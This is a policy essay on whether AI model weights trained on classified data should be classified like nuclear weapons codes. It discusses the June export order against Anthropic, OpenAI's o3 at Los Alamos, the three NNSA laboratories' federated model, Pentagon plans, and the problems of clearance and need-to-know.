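Before anyone sees nuclear weapons data, the government has investigated them and knows their citizenship. Companies that sell software to the public often know only a customer's email address and payment card, neither of which shows citizenship. The June order gave Anthropic a few hours on a Friday evening to apply a rule that depended on its customers' citizenship, which it did not know. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that no mechanism for complying with such an order existed.

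With more notice, an AI company could check identity documents for its most capable models, as banks do, though it would lose the customers who refused and would hold many passport scans that thieves would want. It could also only ask users to declare that they are eligible, as MIT did with PGP. Declarations would not give much protection against foreign intelligence services, whose officers can lie on a form or ask an American to type the question.

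Nationality was also a poor guide to who was dangerous. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the order treated allied governments and Chinese agents alike, even though some allies already relied on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, complained that a country which depends on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that controls this strict encourage buyers to turn to other countries' products, even inferior ones, though the shutdown was too short to show whether buyers did so.

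The episode is limited evidence about classification for other reasons too. It lasted 18 days (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026), too short to show how a lasting ban would affect a developer's revenue or research. The government and Anthropic had been quarreling for months, so it is hard to tell how officials would treat a company they trusted. The worry was cybersecurity, where defenders need the same abilities as attackers, and other models already had the abilities in question. Officials would find it easier to defend a ban on answers about warhead design. The order also restricted access to a running model, whereas an order that only kept the weights secret would have let Anthropic keep selling Fable 5 worldwide.

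Classifying weights the way the government classifies weapons codes would also restrict access, and for more people. The June order was aimed only at foreigners, but Americans would also need clearances to use a classified model.

The government gave up on sorting users by nationality within two weeks. The exemption of June 26 applied to employees of the organizations on Lutnick's list, regardless of nationality. This rule was workable because a company knows which organizations it has contracts with and an employer knows who works for it. For the rest of June, a Canadian at a listed company could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while no American could buy Fable 5.

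## Which model weights do resemble weapons codes?

Anthropic was selling the models in the June dispute, or at least offering them to outside organizations. The government has other models that only cleared people can use, and some of these resemble weapons codes much more closely. They include a copy of an OpenAI model at Los Alamos and a language model that the three weapons laboratories trained together. The Pentagon also wants companies to train military versions of their commercial models on classified data.

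### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, for use on the Venado supercomputer. Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026, describes the delivery in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. By his account, Venado didn't move to a secure network until August, so the guards were protecting OpenAI's trade secret rather than the government's nuclear secrets.

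Scientists at first used Venado for many kinds of research, but since the move they have used it for national security work, including weapons research. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share the machine, and their scientists type questions to o3 from their desks much as people use ChatGPT, though Venado has no connection to the internet. NNSA (2025) listed studies of plutonium aging and guardrails against biological threats among the planned uses. The move also cut off some unclassified research, which is one reason Los Alamos planned two new machines for 2026, one for weapons research and one for more open science.

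Meanwhile, o3 remained an ordinary commercial product. OpenAI had trained it before the laboratory received it. As with any unmodified copy on a classified system, the secrets are in the questions, documents and answers, which never reach OpenAI's own copy of the weights. Vox reports that results from past nuclear tests now serve as training data for AI, but it does not connect this with o3, and the laboratories also train their own models. If o3's weights contained Restricted Data, it would have come from OpenAI's training data, and the copies in OpenAI's data centers would be just as secret as the one at Los Alamos.

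### The laboratories' joint model

Commercial models often answer the laboratories' specialized questions poorly because the relevant documents are not on the internet. In 2025 the three laboratories built their own prototype, called Chandler, according to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*. NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing program, which also pays for the weapons codes, funded it. Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models* gives the purpose as "ND applications", with ND evidently short for nuclear deterrence. The project aims to shorten weapons modernization, which now takes more than ten years.

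The laboratories started from open-weight models. Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, lists versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights, and later a 30-billion-weight model from Nvidia. The laboratories cannot easily share their data, so they used federated learning. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own data for a while and sends only the updated weights to a central server. The server averages them and returns the result, and each site begins the next round from the average. Suppose that three sites with equal amounts of data finish a round with the values 0.30, 0.36 and 0.27 for the same weight. The new value is

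(0.30 + 0.36 + 0.27) ÷ 3 = 0.31.

The server does the same for every other weight. Carlson's test runs had eight such rounds.

The data never leave their site, but the weights contain information about them. In the example, the first site knows its own value and the average, so it can work out that the other two values add up to 0.63. Experiments have shown that updates of this kind can reveal the training data behind them. Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the risk in *From Pilots to Production* and describe reviews and other controls meant to manage it. They add that nobody has yet validated a way to measure such leakage on deployed systems of this scale.

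The laboratories have published only part of the information needed to judge how secret the result is. They developed the method in unclassified experiments, using about two billion tokens of recent scientific papers from arXiv. Kotevska and colleagues report that the laboratories then deployed it on larger classified machines, including El Capitan, and used it to train models on their own data. The paper's replication instructions mention a "classified portion" that nobody outside NNSA's facilities can reproduce, but they do not give its classification level. They also call the data "proprietary", which could include much that is not secret. But classified data is clearly the goal. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the NNSA program, said the agency will need "an enduring capability to train, and consistently retrain" models on it.

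The laboratories have not explained how they mark the trained weights either. Their computing executives agreed on a memorandum covering the transfer of weights between sites, which suggests that they regard the weights as sensitive in themselves. The Narath group's criterion for codes tuned to nuclear test results suggests that the weights of a model trained on Restricted Data should be secret, because training also adjusts parameters to fit data, on a vastly larger scale.

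A thief could carry these weights more easily than a frontier model's. Carlson puts one copy of the 70-billion-weight model at about 130 gigabytes, which would fit on a large memory card.

### The Pentagon's plan since March

The Pentagon's plan would do something similar with frontier models. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes an MIT Technology Review report in which an official said that training on classified data should make the models more accurate at certain tasks. Earlier contracts had covered only older computer vision models and commercially available data, according to The Decoder. The unclassified data for the first tests would include commercial satellite images.

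Since then the Pentagon has put commercial models on more of its networks. The May 2026 agreements also covered Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. In July the cloud company CoreWeave and the defense contractor Leidos set out plans for an AI cloud inside data centers accredited for intelligence work (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). Training a model on secrets would need such a facility. By September the military had its own versions of ChatGPT and Grok, xAI's model, for sensitive but unclassified work. The ChatGPT version keeps users' data inside the military's environment and does not train on it, according to Fortune (2026).

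The Pentagon also tried to change how the models behave. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that Biddle obtained through a lawsuit. The document asks for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this was a draft and that it had rejected the clause. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. Either way, training a model to refuse less often would change its weights without putting any secrets into them, so the result could be a file that only the military uses but that contains nothing classified.

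Neither the Pentagon nor the companies appear to have announced that training on classified data has begun, so the laboratories' joint model is the closest public example.

### Comparing them with a weapons code

| Contrast | Weapons code | o3 on Venado | Three-laboratory model | Planned Pentagon versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Warheads and some related science | General, in use for national security research | General, with extra training for nuclear deterrence | General, with extra training for military work |
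| Inspection | Staff can read the equations and trace some of the tuning | Mostly testing | Mostly testing, but staff know what data they added | Mostly testing, but officials know what data they added |
| Separability | Some parts come out, but tuning affects the whole | Secrets stay outside the weights | Any secrets mix into the weights | Any secrets mix into the weights |
| Maker | Laboratories, with public money | OpenAI, for its customers | Laboratories, starting from open-weight models | Companies working for the government, starting from their own models |
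| Users | Cleared staff | Cleared staff, while the public used the original | Staff of the three laboratories | Military personnel, perhaps across the whole department |

The copy on Venado resembles a weapons code only in who can use it. Weights from classified training resemble one more closely. The government pays for them and no outside customer has ever relied on them, so most of the objections about ownership and lost sales no longer apply. The Pentagon would still have part of the ownership problem, because the finished weights would combine data the department owns with a starting model the company would presumably still own. The laboratories avoided this by starting from models that their makers give away.

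A Llama model with extra training on warhead reports can still do unrelated tasks, such as drafting a cover letter. Those other uses would not exempt it from secrecy, just as having other uses does not exempt a weapons code.

Inspection works a little better here, because the laboratories know exactly which documents they added. They could calculate how likely the model is to reproduce each passage word for word. Sandia's initial set was about 150 million tokens, or 3 million passages of 50 tokens each, which a supercomputer could check easily. The method would still miss a secret reworded by the model, or a conclusion it drew from several documents.

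The laboratories also have the original model, so they can subtract its weights from the new model's to see how much each one changed. But ordinary training changes nearly all the weights slightly, so the comparison does not show which ones hold a particular secret.

### Protecting the whole file

If nobody can tell which weights hold a secret, the cautious course is to give the whole file the highest marking that applies to anything in its training data. The secret share may be tiny. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so Sandia's 150 million tokens are about one part in 100,000 of the training data. Restricting a commercial product because of so small a share would be a large loss to its users. With Sandia's version the loss is much smaller, because the original Llama 3 is still available to everyone who used it before.

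Officials decided in advance which Lasnex outputs were secret, but they cannot do that for the model's answers, so the answers need their own rule. The simplest is to treat every answer as having the same marking as the weights until a derivative classifier has reviewed it. Reviewers would then have to read only the answers someone wanted to take off the classified network.

Such a rule would classify too much. A scientist who used the model to draft an unclassified paper would have to wait for a review, even if the draft used none of the secret data. The laboratory could keep an ordinary commercial model on an unclassified machine for that kind of work and rely on staff to choose the right model.

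Combining a company's model with government secrets also makes the file more attractive to steal. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* raises a related concern about the places where companies and laboratories work together. Weapons systems run on closed networks, but much of the computing around them does not, and partners' security varies. A hacker seeking only a company's model might also reach information close to nuclear work, and officials might mistake the commercial theft for reconnaissance of nuclear systems and overreact.

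### A descendant that falls behind

Training a model on classified data creates a second, restricted version. The company keeps improving and selling the original, while the restricted version stays as it was when its training ended. Nothing the restricted version learned from secret data can go back into the public model, and improvements to the public model reach the classified side only when someone brings in a new weights file.

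Even a plain copy goes out of date quickly. On August 28, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3, which it called OpenAI's latest reasoning model, although OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier. The Llama models that the laboratories trained further had a data cutoff of December 2023, so by 2026 they lacked more than two years of public knowledge, apart from whatever the laboratories had added.

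Replacing a plain copy takes some effort but loses nothing the model knew. The Pentagon did this on a large scale in 2026, after its dispute with Anthropic. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology official, said about 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved to other companies' models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael thought relying on a single model had been a mistake in any case, because the lead in the industry changes every month or even every week.

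Replacing a model that has learned from secrets is harder because the new one has not learned them. Staff must repeat the classified training, testing and review. The basic training takes modest computing. In Carlson's tests, a federated run with an 8-billion-weight model took 28 hours, possibly including time spent waiting for a free machine. Adding reinforcement learning, in which another language model judged the answers, gave better results but took much more computing. Hammond's "consistently retrain" implies doing this work repeatedly. The owners of a weapons code also keep improving it, but they don't have to start again every few months from somebody else's new program.

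If the government retrains too rarely, its staff may prefer AI they can buy themselves. An official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. Much of that gap came from missing features, which a better model would not have fixed. The military's platform for unclassified work did not let the official build AI agents or use the model inside an email inbox.

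### One model, many clearances

Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, does not expect the Pentagon's plan to make secrets public, since the trained versions would be only for the military. According to Engadget, Mehta worries that if the whole department shared one model, people could get information from it above their clearance. The department's platform for unclassified AI serves 3 million military and civilian personnel, according to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), though far fewer would use a secret one.

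Differences in clearance are fairly easy to handle, because the department could train one model for Secret data and another for Top Secret. Need to know divides people much more finely. If the data covered ten subjects and each user could be entitled to any combination of them, there would be

2^10 − 1 = 1,023

possible combinations, and a fully tailored system would need a model for each. Removable modules, if they worked well enough, would reduce that to one base model and ten modules. An output filter could also check each answer against the user's permissions, but it would have to recognize a secret in any wording.

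Another option is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the weights. Kotevska and colleagues warn that it can make a model materially less useful, and that researchers have tested the improved versions only in controlled settings. It also hides one document better than it hides a fact that appears in thousands of documents, as the basic facts about a warhead probably do.

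Los Alamos has a tool that avoids the problem by keeping the secrets out of the weights. *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) describes Terrier, a chatbot on the classified network that lets weapons researchers search more than two million documents. Terrier looks up documents relevant to each question and answers from them. The documents remain separate files, so the laboratory can check a user's clearance and need to know for each one. Bartman lists these checks among the obstacles the team had to overcome.

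Terrier doesn't meet the need that led the three laboratories to train a model together. A search tool has to have the documents, and Carlson explains that the laboratories cannot easily share theirs, although the knowledge in them would be useful to the others. A trained model could pass on that knowledge without the documents. The researchers hope it will "not memorize or replicate the shared data but still understand it". But Restricted Data is still restricted when it is reworded, and need-to-know rules limit what people may learn as well as which files they may open. If the joint model understood Livermore's secret data, a Sandia employee could learn something from it that a Livermore colleague would not have been allowed to tell them.
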